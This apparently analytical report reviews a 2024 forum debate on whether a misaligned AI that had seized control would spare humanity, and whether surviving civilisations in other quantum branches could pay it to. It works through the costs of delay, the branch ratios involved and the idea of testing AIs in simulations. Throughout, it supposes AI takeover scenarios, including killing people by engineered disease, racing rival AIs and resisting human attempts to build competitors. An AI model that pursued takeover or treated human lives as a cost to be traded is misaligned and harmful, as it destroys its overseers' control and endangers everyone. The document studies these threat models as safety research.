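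Because its industry grows by doubling, the AI can recover quickly from a smaller start. If it has to start again off Earth with a hundredth of the equipment it could have had, it is fewer than seven doublings behind. If its industry doubles every month, the delay is less than seven months, which means a loss of about 10⁻¹⁰ in an empty universe.

Greenblatt gives similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where he works. He thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AIs would give up probably well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually control. Ord's loss rate supports this, since a full year's delay would lose only a fifth of a billionth, provided that no aliens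 are competing for the same space.

Doing without the Sun altogether would set the AI back more. The next star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light years away, so an AI that had to get its first star there would start more than four years late. It would lose around 10⁻⁹ of the total value it could otherwise obtain, which is a trillion times what the Sun itself is worth to it.

The AI might also lose nothing from the delay. Matolcsi points out that a sensible AI has a lot to think about before it launches probes that it might lose control of. It has to solve its own version of the alignment problem, making sure that its successors share its goals, and it may want to work out which distant trades are worth making. If that takes five years, and building factories on Mars instead of Earth adds one year to a two-year job, the factories will still be ready two years before the AI needs them.

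### Impatience, rivals and modest goals

The figures above assume that the AI doesn't mind when it gets its paperclips. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would lose about 1% of what it values if it were delayed by a year, a sparing cost of 10⁻². That is fifty million times what a patient AI loses in an empty universe. A month's delay would lose it almost a tenth of a percent. Even at a discount rate of about a thousandth of a percent a year, it would lose one part in a million from a month's delay.

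The AI's impatience also reduces the value of what the winners can offer. If they took a century to start making paperclips, an AI with a 1% annual discount rate would value the offer little more than a third as much as if they started immediately. If they started only after crossing the galaxy, the offer would be worth practically nothing to it. The winners would therefore have to make the paperclips early, with whatever resources they had near home.

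An AI like this doesn't much want the distant universe either. A star it could reach in a thousand years is worth less to it than one twenty-thousandth of a star today. Greenblatt concludes in the Redwood Research notes that such an AI has less to gain from taking over, particularly if the takeover is slow, and is more likely to accept a deal from humans beforehand. So the AIs that would lose the most from delay may be less likely to end up in charge.

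Competition can make a patient AI hurry too. To such an AI, a short delay matters only if a rival is after the same resources. Suppose two AIs are racing to build up their industries, each doubling in size every month, and one falls a month behind because it spares humans. It is now half the size of the other. If they later divide everything in proportion to size, it gets a third instead of half, which is a third less than it would have had. If they fight instead, it may lose everything.

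Greenblatt mentions a race between AIs, in which any that spared humans would fall behind, as a case where a small motive to keep humans alive would not be enough. This requires the AIs to fail to coordinate. If they all agreed to spare humans, none would fall behind, and such an agreement looks easy compared with trading across branches. The danger is greatest when there are many AIs and at least one can't be trusted to keep the agreement.

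An AI has much less to lose if it cares only about a modest goal, such as surviving, protecting its reward signal, or finishing a hard but limited task. Matolcsi would ask more of such an AI, requesting that it hand the world to a successor aligned with humans. The successor would protect the old AI and leave it enough room to finish its task. In the winners' simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive or achieve its goal. One that merely left humans alone would get an even chance, and one that did unnecessary harm would get at most a one in four chance. An AI that wants only to survive would double its chances by leaving Earth alone, while giving up almost nothing.

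Yudkowsky doubts that many superintelligences will be so easily satisfied. In the MIRI essay he suggests that an AI whose goals come out of training may want a hundred different things, and that every extra bit of energy will probably help it get at least slightly more of one of them. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that isn't lazy, because that could take the least effort. If he is right, c is rarely zero, but it could still be very small, because an AI that gets nearly all it wants from one galaxy would lose very little by giving up three galaxies at the edge of the reachable universe.

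### Whether living humans are dangerous

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum that hosted the 2024 exchange, thinks the calculations of delay leave out the main drawback for the AI, which is that living humans make its victory less certain. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he argues that during every extra year the AI spends getting established, somebody could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could hit. He accepts that once the AI is certain of victory, keeping humans might take few resources, though still more than he thinks it would be worth.

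If sparing humans adds a probability h that the AI loses everything, it adds h to the sparing cost c, and h can easily outweigh the rest of c. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once in a hundred million years, so a year of exposure to that risk alone would add 10⁻⁸ to c, the same as Matolcsi's limit. An AI that could take over the world could presumably deflect an asteroid, but humans are harder to predict. A one in ten thousand chance that they produce a rival which defeats the AI would put c at 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the winners' whole budget in the example.

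Soares has a similar worry, that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another. He suspects the AI would find it easier to take them apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they built next. Matolcsi's terms require the AI to stop humans from building another superintelligence, so it would have to watch them closely, at least at first.

Matolcsi replied to Habryka that he would be surprised if keeping humanity alive caused more than a year's delay. He agreed that the takeover itself could be very violent, but could not see why hunting down everybody in Argentina would be an important part of it. This seems a good answer for most of the world's population. Building a superintelligence takes large amounts of computing hardware, which is hard to hide from an AI that controls the planet, and people without that hardware are not much of a threat. The danger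 also ends once the AI has copies of itself around other stars, because nothing humans do on Earth could then make it lose everything.

It is harder to say whether the remaining risk would be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and c depends directly on the answer. Nobody in the exchange tried to estimate it. A patient AI with no alien neighbours would lose more from a one-in-a-billion chance of defeat than from four years of delay.

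Killing people carries risks too. One commenter under *The Sun is big* argued that people who learn that an AI means to take them apart will fight it, and that the AI must also overcome whatever laws protect them and live with a reputation for violence among other AIs. In return, it would gain a small quantity of atoms that it could find almost anywhere else. If these were the only considerations, c would be negative and the AI would leave humans alone without being offered anything. Another commenter replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could use an engineered disease or microscopic machines to kill everybody at once, before anyone could resist. The ability to fight back therefore makes humans both harder to kill and more dangerous to spare. If they are helpless, both the difficulty and the danger are close to zero.

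### What the winners would be paying for

So far "sparing humans" has meant leaving them on Earth after the AI has taken over. The winners might also want the AI to kill nobody during the takeover, or might settle for having it store people's minds and bring them back later. The AI would want very different amounts in return for each of these.

**A takeover without deaths.** Here restraint hurts the AI by lowering its chance of winning. If it would succeed half the time using every available weapon and 49% of the time if it avoided killing people, it loses one fiftieth of its expected resources by holding back. A winner offering one millionth of its own resources could not compensate it for that. The deal would work only if restraint lowered the AI's chance of success by less than about one part in a million, and it is hard to imagine an AI being that sure of its odds in the middle of a war.

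The AI would have to give up more to spare some people than others. Matolcsi thinks an offer too small to protect countries that stand between the AI and power would probably still protect Papua New Guinea, which the AI would gain nothing by bombing. He quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50%. Greenblatt thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, and that weaker AIs are likely to kill more because they would find it harder to win by other means. Failed attempts by earlier AIs could also kill many. But an AI that needs human allies for a while may do better by killing fewer people, in which case it gives up nothing by sparing them.

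In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt distinguishes saving Earth from saving only the people on it. Saving Earth means preventing catastrophic damage to the environment, and he expects this to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. The AI would give up even less if it boiled the oceans, destroyed the biosphere and kept humans in a shelter.

Shelters take resources, however. A commenter under *The Sun is big* pointed out that once machines are taking Earth apart, air and food become expensive products that have to be manufactured. An AI willing to spend a dollar on your survival might find that a dollar isn't enough. The resources needed are still tiny compared with those of a universe. Even at a megawatt per person, ten thousand times what a body uses, eight billion people would need only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. The AI would have to finish the shelters before Earth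 became uninhabitable, so it would again lose mainly time.

**Stored minds.** The AI could scan people's brains, keep the data, and later run the minds as software or give them new bodies. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans only as software might take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, and perhaps less. The AI would lose a trillionth by waiting about two days. Storage would also address most of Habryka's worry, since stored people can't build a rival AI. Habryka suggests that the AI might scan brains quickly and revive humanity a few years later.

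Scanning people and storing their minds may not count as survival. Greenblatt treats scanning people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection. Matolcsi would give two planets for stored minds instead of ten, and only if his advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like those of the original people. The winners might therefore value stored minds a fifth as much as people left free on Earth, while the AI would give up as little as a thousandth as much to keep them. If the winners have little to offer, or the AI is in a hurry, this might be the only bargain they can make.

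In his notes, Greenblatt also guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%. Most of the rest comes from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people.

Those numbers are high because Greenblatt doesn't assume that the AI would spare humans just because doing so takes few resources. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, whether from its own preferences or from payments of the kind discussed here, and about 20% likely that a small motive would fail. The AI might be impatient, be caught in a race, or never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at carrying out small, easy tasks unrelated to their main work, and Greenblatt considers it plausible, though unlikely,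 that an AI would be too. A payment that just covers c would do little about that, but a much larger one might get the AI to attend to the task.

For small values the separate costs simply add up:

c ≈ m + T × (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 3/A + ρ) + h

Here m is the share of matter and energy that humans use, T is the delay in years, A is the number of years until aliens would arrive, ρ is the AI's yearly discount rate, and h is the added chance that the AI loses everything. The total is usually close to its largest term. The table gives c for each kind of survival under different assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, the AI is patient and has no rivals or alien neighbours.

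| What survives | Assumption | c | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored minds | AI in secure control | about 10⁻¹² or less | Redwood Research |
| Stored minds | two days' delay, AI discounts by 1% a year | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | own arithmetic |
| Humans in shelters | AI in secure control | between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ | Redwood Research, from the prices on either side |
| Humans on Earth | no delay, AI gives up the whole Sun's output | 10⁻²¹ | own arithmetic |
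| Humans on Earth | one month's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | own arithmetic from Ord's rate |
| Humans on Earth | one year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Ord's rate, as Matolcsi gives it |
| Humans on Earth | one year's delay, aliens 100 million years from arriving | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | own arithmetic; Matolcsi has 10⁻⁸ |
| Humans on Earth | one in a million added chance of defeat | 10⁻⁶ | own arithmetic |
| Humans on Earth | one year's delay, AI discounts by 1% a year | 10⁻² | own arithmetic |
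| Humans on Earth | AI falls one doubling behind an equal rival | one third or more | own arithmetic |
| Everyone, including during the takeover | force would add nothing to the AI's chances | zero, or less if it needs allies | own arithmetic |
| Everyone, including during the takeover | restraint cuts the chance of success from 50% to 49% | 2 × 10⁻² | own arithmetic |

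## The share of branches in which humans keep control

In the example used so far, the winners can offer enough only if the branch ratio r is at least 1 in 100. A 20% share of branches would easily meet that threshold, since 20% against 80% makes r one quarter. But giving humanity a 20% chance of keeping control doesn't imply that it does so in 20% of branches, as Soares warned in the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He guesses that the present situation already leads to the same outcome in nearly all branches, and that we just don't know which outcome it is.

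### Credence and branch share

A credence is how strongly somebody believes something. Suppose a gardener finds an old packet of seeds. If the packet stayed dry, about 90% of the seeds will sprout, and if damp got in, almost none will. She thinks the two are equally likely, so her credence that any particular seed will sprout is about 45%. But she expects either about 90% of the packet to sprout or almost none of it, not 45%.

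Humanity's chances may depend mostly on facts that are the same in every branch. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares imagines somebody who is 50/50 on whether humans can solve the alignment problem. Perhaps the facts of computer science allow a civilisation to bumble its way to a safe AI, or perhaps they make the task far too hard for ours. Those facts don't vary between branches. Soares adds that we also don't know how far argument can move the public, or how sensibly governments respond when public opinion shifts. These things also hardly vary among branches that divide today. Only chance events, such as who catches flu or which child a couple conceives, lead to different outcomes in different branches.

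Branch shares also enter into decisions differently from ordinary ignorance. Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that a believer in many worlds has nothing to be uncertain about when the world splits, since every outcome happens. She interprets the quantum probabilities as how much a rational person cares about each of their future branches. The bargain works only if the AI cares in the same way about branches that split from its own in the past, which are not in its future. If it does, r measures how much the winners' branches matter to it compared with its own. The AI's doubts about computer science are still ordinary ignorance, which more thinking might resolve.

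### What an AI that has won should believe

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that humans keep control in 90% of branches, and a 50% chance that they keep control in one in 10¹². The expected share of branches in which humans keep control is then about 45%.

An AI that has taken over knows one more thing, which is that humans lost in its own branch. If the hopeful hypothesis is true, they lose in only a tenth of branches. If the grim one is true, they lose in practically all of them. The AI's credence in the grim hypothesis should therefore be

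(0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

The gardener would assign the same probability to damp if her first seed failed. One commenter in the 2024 thread described a similar pair of possibilities, in which the chance of survival is 10⁻²⁰ if alignment is almost impossible and 95% if it is easy. Someone who initially considers the two equally likely should expect a victorious AI to assign about 95% probability to alignment being almost impossible (own arithmetic, as is the rest of this example).

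There are now two ways to set r. The average ratio is the winners' expected measure divided by the losers', which is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The inferred ratio is the one the AI reaches by working out which hypothesis is true. It is 0.9/0.1, or 9, if most branches survive, and 10⁻¹² if almost none do.

| How the AI counts | r | Least it accepts if sparing humans costs 10⁻⁸ | Largest cost that a budget of one millionth covers |
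|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both hypotheses | 0.82 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Infers that 90% of branches survive | 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Infers that one in 10¹² survives | 10⁻¹² | 10,000 universes | 10⁻¹⁸ |

An AI that is 91% sure of the grim hypothesis should still demand no more than the first row if it cares only about expected paperclips. It has a 9% chance of being in a world where humans keep control in nine branches for every one in which they lose it, and 9% of 9 is again about 0.82. The worlds in which a victorious AI is least likely to find itself are also those with the most human-controlled branches per lost branch, and the two effects cancel exactly. The AI's demand therefore stays the same when it learns that it has won, until it also learns why.

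### Which ratio the AI bargains on

An AI that learns the true ratio can still bargain using the average ratio if it follows the policy it would have chosen before investigating. In the example, the winners would then have more than enough resources for the deal. If the AI instead acted on what it found, it would refuse in 91% of the cases where it has to choose, weighted by its own credence.

Greenblatt argues that agents should honour the policy they would have chosen beforehand. He imagines several civilisations that each give themselves a 50% chance of losing to AI. Each could think for a while and find out whether its true chance of losing is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. He points out that all of them would rather agree to bail each other out first and think afterwards. He compares this to a bet on the twentieth digit of pi, where the person offering the bet hasn't looked up the digit and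 the person taking it easily could. Updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow whatever policy looked best before it learned its situation, was meant for such cases.

Soares accepts some of this. He agrees that if somebody pays you to ignore a fact when making a decision, you should take the money if it is worth more to you than using the fact. That could be fine for a late digit of pi. But your civilisation's competence seems to him too closely tied to your ability to reason at all, and an offer that becomes void if you think about it too hard should make you suspicious. He also says that nobody yet has a full account of how to be updateless about logical facts.

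The winners would have to be updateless as well. In the example, a civilisation that has won can be practically certain that it lives in the world where 90% of branches survive. To save the Earths lost in that world, it would need to give only 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ of its universe to AIs that know the true ratio. AIs that use the average ratio would demand eleven times as much. The extra would go towards saving Earths in the grim world, which the winners by then know was never real. They could still give it, as someone might keep to an insurance contract after learning that their house was never at risk, but they would need to care about having been the kind of people who would agree to such a contract beforehand.

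Matolcsi's terms push the AI towards the average, because they require it to bind itself before it becomes much smarter. One commenter pointed out that an AI can't know without looking that humans never had a chance, and that to pass the winners' test it has to promise to spare them before it looks. Another replied that superintelligences trading across branches can take as long as they like to work things out. The first commenter then suggested that the winners should concentrate their simulations in worlds where they had won by luck, so that an AI's chance of being in a simulation would barely depend on how likely humans had been to win. In the model, this means raising the payment share s as r falls, which works until the winners have committed their whole universe.

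Matolcsi has two more suggestions for an AI that looks anyway. The winners could simulate Earths that are worse organised than their own, so that an AI on a badly run Earth would suspect that better ones exist. They could also interfere with a simulated AI's thinking so that it always concludes that humans had almost no hope. A real AI that reached the same conclusion then couldn't trust it. He isn't sure the winners would have the right to do this to a mind they had made. Greenblatt thinks these measures help only if the AI reasons badly about decisions.

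The disagreement is about how a superintelligence would or should reason, and the model can take either ratio. But it makes no sense to cite a 20% chance of success as evidence about the ratio an AI would infer on an Earth that had just failed.

### Seventy-five coincidences

Soares's 75 even-odds quantum coincidences concern the inferred ratio on such an Earth. Each coincidence halves the measure of the branches that are still on course to win, so after 75 of them the survivors have a share of

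2⁻⁷⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻²³

For everything they own to buy one star, a universe would need to hold at least 2⁷⁵ stars, or about 4 × 10²².

This is somewhat more than the figure of at least 10²¹ stars used above for the reachable universe. With exactly 10²¹ stars, the survivors' whole universe would be worth about a fortieth of a star to the AI after 75 coincidences, and the break-even point would be 70. Soares's figure is closer to the counts usually given for the observable universe, which includes many stars that nobody starting now could reach. The difference hardly matters to his argument, because five coincidences more or fewer change the total only by a factor of 32 (own arithmetic).

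A star is probably the wrong measure of what survivors must give the AI, which loses far more from a year's delay than from giving up the Sun, as the last section showed. If the loss from a year's delay is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the figure for an empty universe, survivors who gave everything could make up for it only if they were at most 32 coincidences away from the losers. With Matolcsi's figure of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 26. So humanity could be much closer to victory than Soares's threshold and still have no survivors with enough resources to save it.

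Seventy-five is only a threshold, and Soares guesses that the true share is lower. If a population of humans comes nowhere near solving the problem, he expects the share of branches in which those same people survive, by their own standard of who counts as the same, to be far below 2⁻⁷⁵. As a very rough rule, he thinks the number of coincidences needed should be about the number of bits it would take to specify a friendly AI to people with that population's knowledge. Seventy-five bits is about nine characters of computer text. If the missing knowledge would fill even one line of a page, the share would by this rule be far below 2⁻⁷⁵.

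That rule seems too pessimistic if humans have ways to win other than finding the answer by chance. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a war over Taiwan might stop chip production while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to legalise designer-baby experiments, giving the resulting geniuses time to solve the problem. Each such story is unlikely, but their shares add up. If there were a million separate routes to victory and each needed 75 coincidences of its own, their combined share would be the same as for a single route that needed 55 (own arithmetic).

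### How much one person's luck is worth

Soares had written about branches that divide at the last minute, and part of the early argument arose because Matolcsi took him to mean the last sixty seconds. Once they agreed that he could mean years, Matolcsi asked why anyone who believed in a share of 2⁻⁷⁵ would work on AI safety. He argued that quantum events settled which child Soares's parents conceived, so if all the quantum events of the last fifty years together can change humanity's odds by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵, Soares's entire career can't change them by more than that either. Soares would then do more good by buying bednets against malaria.

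Soares first replied that one should still try to save a fully deterministic world, so long as one doesn't know whether it will be saved. This is true, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's question about how much difference trying could make. Soares then conceded that fifty years is enough time for chance to change who is in the population, and that his claim was much more likely to hold over years than over decades.

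To quantify the argument, Greenblatt assumed that Soares is 35, that chance at the time of his conception decided whether he would exist, and that without him the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. He thought that if the effect were far smaller, Soares might want to spend his time differently. On these assumptions, a single quantum event 35 years ago could shift humanity's odds by 10⁻¹⁰, which is about four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. Using all 75 events well could presumably shift them by more.

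Greenblatt then repeated the calculation with only ten years available. Nobody can replace Soares in that time, but about ten quantum events could change the weather or which children are born, and so determine whether he gets sick and loses a week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a twenty-year career, so it should be worth about a thousandth as much as his existence, which comes to 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. Greenblatt added that there must be more efficient ways to use ten events.

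The share of survivors could be a little lower than these figures, because the lucky events don't happen in every branch. Ten even-odds events all go the right way in about one branch in a thousand, so the ten-year argument guarantees a share of only about 10⁻¹⁶, which is still several million times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵ (own arithmetic).

Matolcsi bases his estimate on a single year. He thinks it hard to argue that someone as important to the outcome as Soares has less than a 0.1% chance each year of dying, falling badly ill or losing a career to scandal, and smaller setbacks are much more common. A year from now, the luckiest tenth of branches should therefore contain at least a hundredth of a year more of such work than a typical branch. But if only 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches survive, the survival rate in the luckiest tenth can't be more than ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi concludes that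 a whole year of Soares's work could lower the risk by at most 2⁻⁶², about one in five quintillion. (Scaling up from a hundredth of a year gives a figure closer to 2⁻⁶⁵.) He grants that this might still be worth doing, because the whole future is at stake, but if the figure were 2⁻¹⁰⁰ he would recommend working on malaria instead.

Soares answered that they were talking about different worlds. He agreed that in some worlds he finds plausible, the chance of survival from today is well above 2⁻⁷⁵, and he works for those worlds because his choices matter there. His claim was about worlds in which Earth is utterly doomed. His best guess was that saving us now in those worlds would take more than 75 quantum events, but he wasn't sure. He hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that a good argument could change his mind. He had said earlier that it would not shock him to learn that humanity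 was more than a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm away from the other outcome.

Both sides can be right. Suppose Soares gives a 1% credence to a world in which his existence lowers the risk by one in a hundred million, and 99% to worlds in which it makes no difference. His expected effect is then one in ten billion, as Greenblatt assumed, yet on a doomed Earth the share of surviving branches could be arbitrarily small. Greenblatt noted this difficulty in a parenthesis, calling the argument messy because he had averaged over whether the facts make Soares useful, when he wanted the effect on the quantum branches. His reasoning and Matolcsi's therefore set a lower bound on the average ratio, but not on the ratio that an AI would infer after working out that its humans never came close to keeping control.

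The bargain also becomes difficult only when humans keep control in a very small share of branches. Greenblatt says that a share of one in ten billion would still be "rough from a trade perspective". This fits the model, in which survivors with that share could compensate the AI for about six months' delay by giving it their whole universe. With a share of 10⁻¹³, they could compensate it for about four hours. Matolcsi likewise accepts that at one in a billion it becomes difficult to compensate the AI for keeping people physically alive, if that delays it by a year.

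### When the branches divide

All these shares depend on a starting date. The winners' measure means little until someone decides which winners to count, usually by picking a moment and counting only the branches that split from ours after it.

The share of branches in which humans keep control depends on the date from which it is measured, because it is an average over everything that could happen after that date. On an Earth where humans lose, the share has fallen to zero by the moment of defeat. If they lost through bad luck, measuring from a date before the bad luck gives a higher share. If they lost because the problem was too hard for them, moving the date back a few years raises the share very little. A substantial increase requires a date early enough that a wiser civilisation could have developed instead.

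Soares describes the range in terms of which humans would give up resources to save us. Near one end are people who have already seen the skies darken and heard the self-replicating factories coming. He thinks 2⁻⁷⁵ would overstate their chance of survival. Towards the other end are people whose history split from ours long ago. More of them survive, but they care less about us in particular and have many more lost populations to save (see the next section). He doesn't know whether the points of no return lie weeks, months or years before the end, but he doubts that it is decades.

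| When branches divide | Who the survivors are | What the 2024 thread offers on their share |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes before defeat | the very people who are about to die | far below 2⁻⁷⁵ (Soares) |
| About ten years before | mostly the same people, with different luck | at least 10⁻¹³ on average (Greenblatt); probably below 2⁻⁷⁵ if Earth is doomed (Soares) |
| 35 to 50 years before | the same older people, with different children | at least 10⁻¹⁰ on average (Greenblatt); very likely above 2⁻⁷⁵ even if Earth is doomed (Soares) |
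| 200 years before | nobody now alive | high enough for the bargain (Matolcsi, without a figure) |
| 12,000 years before | other histories of our species | probably below 1% if we fail (Soares) |

None of these is a measurement. In the last row, Soares doubts that humans survive in anything like 1% of branches, even counting from about the end of the last ice age, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. Failure seems to him to be tied to the course of recorded history. He guesses that a different outcome would require going back at least a generation and hoping that changes in the weather produced an unusually capable set of people. In another comment, he asks how many bits it would take in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science, and says he has no idea.

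The earliest date someone can accept depends on whom they regard as the same person. Soares once watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and grieve that a different person would get to eat it. For that friend, people in different branches become different people within seconds. Matolcsi, by contrast, says that in most branches that start today, somebody two years from now will have his memories and identity card, and he expects that person to want to save the others. Greenblatt suggests that someone who cares about genetic copies could go back to their birth, and someone who cares about the experiences that formed them could go back to about the age of sixteen.

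Considering an earlier split can help a lot even if the survivors care less about us. Greenblatt thinks that people who split from us 35 years ago would value us at least a tenth as much as if they had never split. Many of them are over fifty and exist in both branches, and they would care about other versions of themselves and their children. On his figures, moving the split from ten years ago to 35 years ago multiplies the average share by a thousand. If the survivors cut their budget to a tenth because we are less like them, they can still cover a cost a hundred times as large (own arithmetic).

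The date also affects whether promises made today contribute anything, as Matolcsi believes they do. Soares compares him to a child who watches a fireman rescue a woman and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child's decision has hardly anything to do with the rescue. Matolcsi accepts the comparison if the rescuers come from dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional example of a much better run Earth. If they are genetic copies of people alive now, he thinks their choices and ours are fairly strongly linked. He asked whether, on Soares's view, he should appeal only to people over forty, since only they have surviving counterparts.

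Matolcsi favours an early starting date and sees no reason to start from the present rather than from 200 years ago. He cares that some civilisations are enough like ours for his post to be evidence of what they do. They need only have been unsure, before they won, whether they would win, and he expects this was true of most human civilisations that build AI. This gives him a much larger pool of winners, but it also means that the people who honour the bargain have never heard of anyone now living. The personal motive that made the bargain attractive, wanting one's own friends and their children to live, therefore has to extend to strangers.

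### The ratio that each cost requires

If the budget is one millionth, and the AI fully trusts the payment and does not discount it for distance, r must be at least a million times c. The table applies this to the main costs from the last section. The final column gives the largest number of chance events, each with even odds, that can separate a lost Earth from victory without exceeding the winners' budget. All calculations are this report's own.

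| What the AI gives up | c | r needed | Share of branches that must survive | Coincidences allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's whole output, no delay | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | one in 10¹⁵ | 49 |
| Storage for human minds | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | one in a million | 19 |
| One month's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | one in 50,000 | 15 |
| One year's delay, empty universe | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | one in 5,000 | 12 |
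| One year's delay, Matolcsi's upper bound | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 1% | 6 |
| One year's delay, aliens 100 million years from arriving | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻² | 3% | 5 |
| One in a million added chance of defeat | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| One year's delay, AI discounts by 1% a year | 10⁻² | 10,000 | 99.99% | none |
| Restraint that cuts the chance of takeover from 50% to 49% | 2 × 10⁻² | 20,000 | 99.995% | none |

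Matolcsi writes in a footnote that only an astronomically low chance of solving alignment would defeat his argument. This is true if the AI gives up only Earth and loses no time. Earth's matter is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of the reachable universe, so even if humans kept control in only one branch in 10²⁰, they could compensate the AI with a millionth of their resources there. But the claim fails for the delay he discusses later in the same post. He puts the AI's loss from it at up to one part in a hundred million, and expects that people could quite easily set aside one part in ten million as compensation. With those figures, r, the ratio of human-controlled to AI-controlled branches, must be at least one tenth, so humans must keep control in at least about 9% of branches.

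The average ratio of 0.82 from the two-hypothesis example would be high enough for every row down to the aliens, but slightly too low for the row on an added chance of defeat. An AI that inferred a ratio of 10⁻¹² would turn down everything except the Sun.

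## Many lost civilisations and many kinds of AI sharing one payment

The arithmetic so far covers winners who pay one kind of AI to save one lost civilisation. But humans might lose to AIs with any of a huge number of goals, and those AIs might wipe out a huge number of different civilisations. If the winners divided one payment among all these AIs, each AI's share might be too small to matter to it.

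Soares wrote in 2022 that if humans survive in 1% of branches, the other 99% are split among AIs with many different goals. Paperclip maximisers might get 1%, builders of giant gold obelisks another 1%, and so on down a very long list. The survivors would struggle to work out exactly what had killed the people in the other branches.

A commenter under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* tried to estimate how many AIs would have to be paid. If it takes 100 bits to describe one AI's goals, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs to pay, at ten planets each. The observable universe has enough atoms for about 10³⁰ Earths, so the winners could pay for only 10²⁹ simulations even if they spent everything. The commenter concluded that the offer would be worth a thousandth of a planet to an AI, which would rather keep the whole planet it already had. However, the commenter wrote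 2¹⁰⁰ as 10³³, when it is about 10³⁰. With the right figure, the offer is worth about 0.8 of a planet (own arithmetic), which is still too little, and every extra bit in the description would halve it.

### Paying each kind at the rate it occurs

Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to pay every AI. The winners in each branch can spin a "quantum wheel", which uses a quantum event to choose one AI from all those that humans might have built, and pay only that one. Different branches choose different AIs, so every AI is paid in some branch.

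The wheel must pick each kind of AI in proportion to how often that kind occurs. Suppose there are only three kinds, and the winners and losers have equal measure. As before, an AI that spares humans gives up 10⁻⁸ of its universe, and the winners give up a millionth of theirs. The table adds up what each kind gives up and receives across all branches, counting the lost branches together as one universe (own arithmetic).

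| What the AI wants | Share of lost branches | Gives up | Receives | Received for each unit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 60% | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Gold obelisks | 30% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| Corkscrews | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

The obelisk builders receive half as much as the paperclip maximisers, but only half as many of them give anything up. Every kind gets back r·s/c times what it gives, however rare it is. With 2¹⁰⁰ kinds, each would occur in a tiny fraction of the lost branches and receive payment in the same tiny fraction of the winning ones, so the two fractions would cancel. The commenter's calculation compared the resources of one winning universe with the AIs of 2¹⁰⁰ losing ones.

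The winners could instead split the payment between all the kinds of AI in every branch, which gives the same totals. The advantage of the wheel is that each branch has only one kind to pay instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Another commenter thought the argument should work even without many worlds, if the AI follows the policy that looked best beforehand and has a reasonable prior over possible worlds.

A third illustrated the idea with resurrection. If you tried to bring back a dead friend by filling a computer file with quantum noise, you would almost certainly produce a stranger, but some people making the same attempt in other branches would produce your friend. If everyone agrees to look after whoever turns up, every dead person comes back somewhere.

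The winners don't need to know the shares exactly. If they guessed equal thirds in the example, the paperclip maximisers would still get back 56 times what they gave up, the obelisk builders 111 times and the corkscrew makers 333 times. The deal would fail only for a kind whose frequency the winners underestimated by more than a hundredfold. Giving shares to AIs that never occur is much worse, because the winners get nothing in return. If 999 spins in every 1,000 landed on an AI that nobody builds in any branch, the three real kinds would get back only a tenth of what they gave up (own arithmetic).

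Matolcsi thinks the winners could avoid this quite easily by simulating how such AIs come to exist. He adds in a footnote that acausal reasoning is hard and that he is a little worried he has the argument wrong.

### One survivor for a billion dead

The number of lost populations cancels in much the same way. Soares objected that survivors whose history split from ours long ago have "loads and loads" of lost populations to worry about, and little to spare for us. Matolcsi answered that these survivors also have loads of branches, and that only the ratio of saved worlds to failed ones matters. This is the branch ratio r, which is already in the AI's condition. Including more civilisations adds both winners and losers, so it helps or hurts only by changing r.

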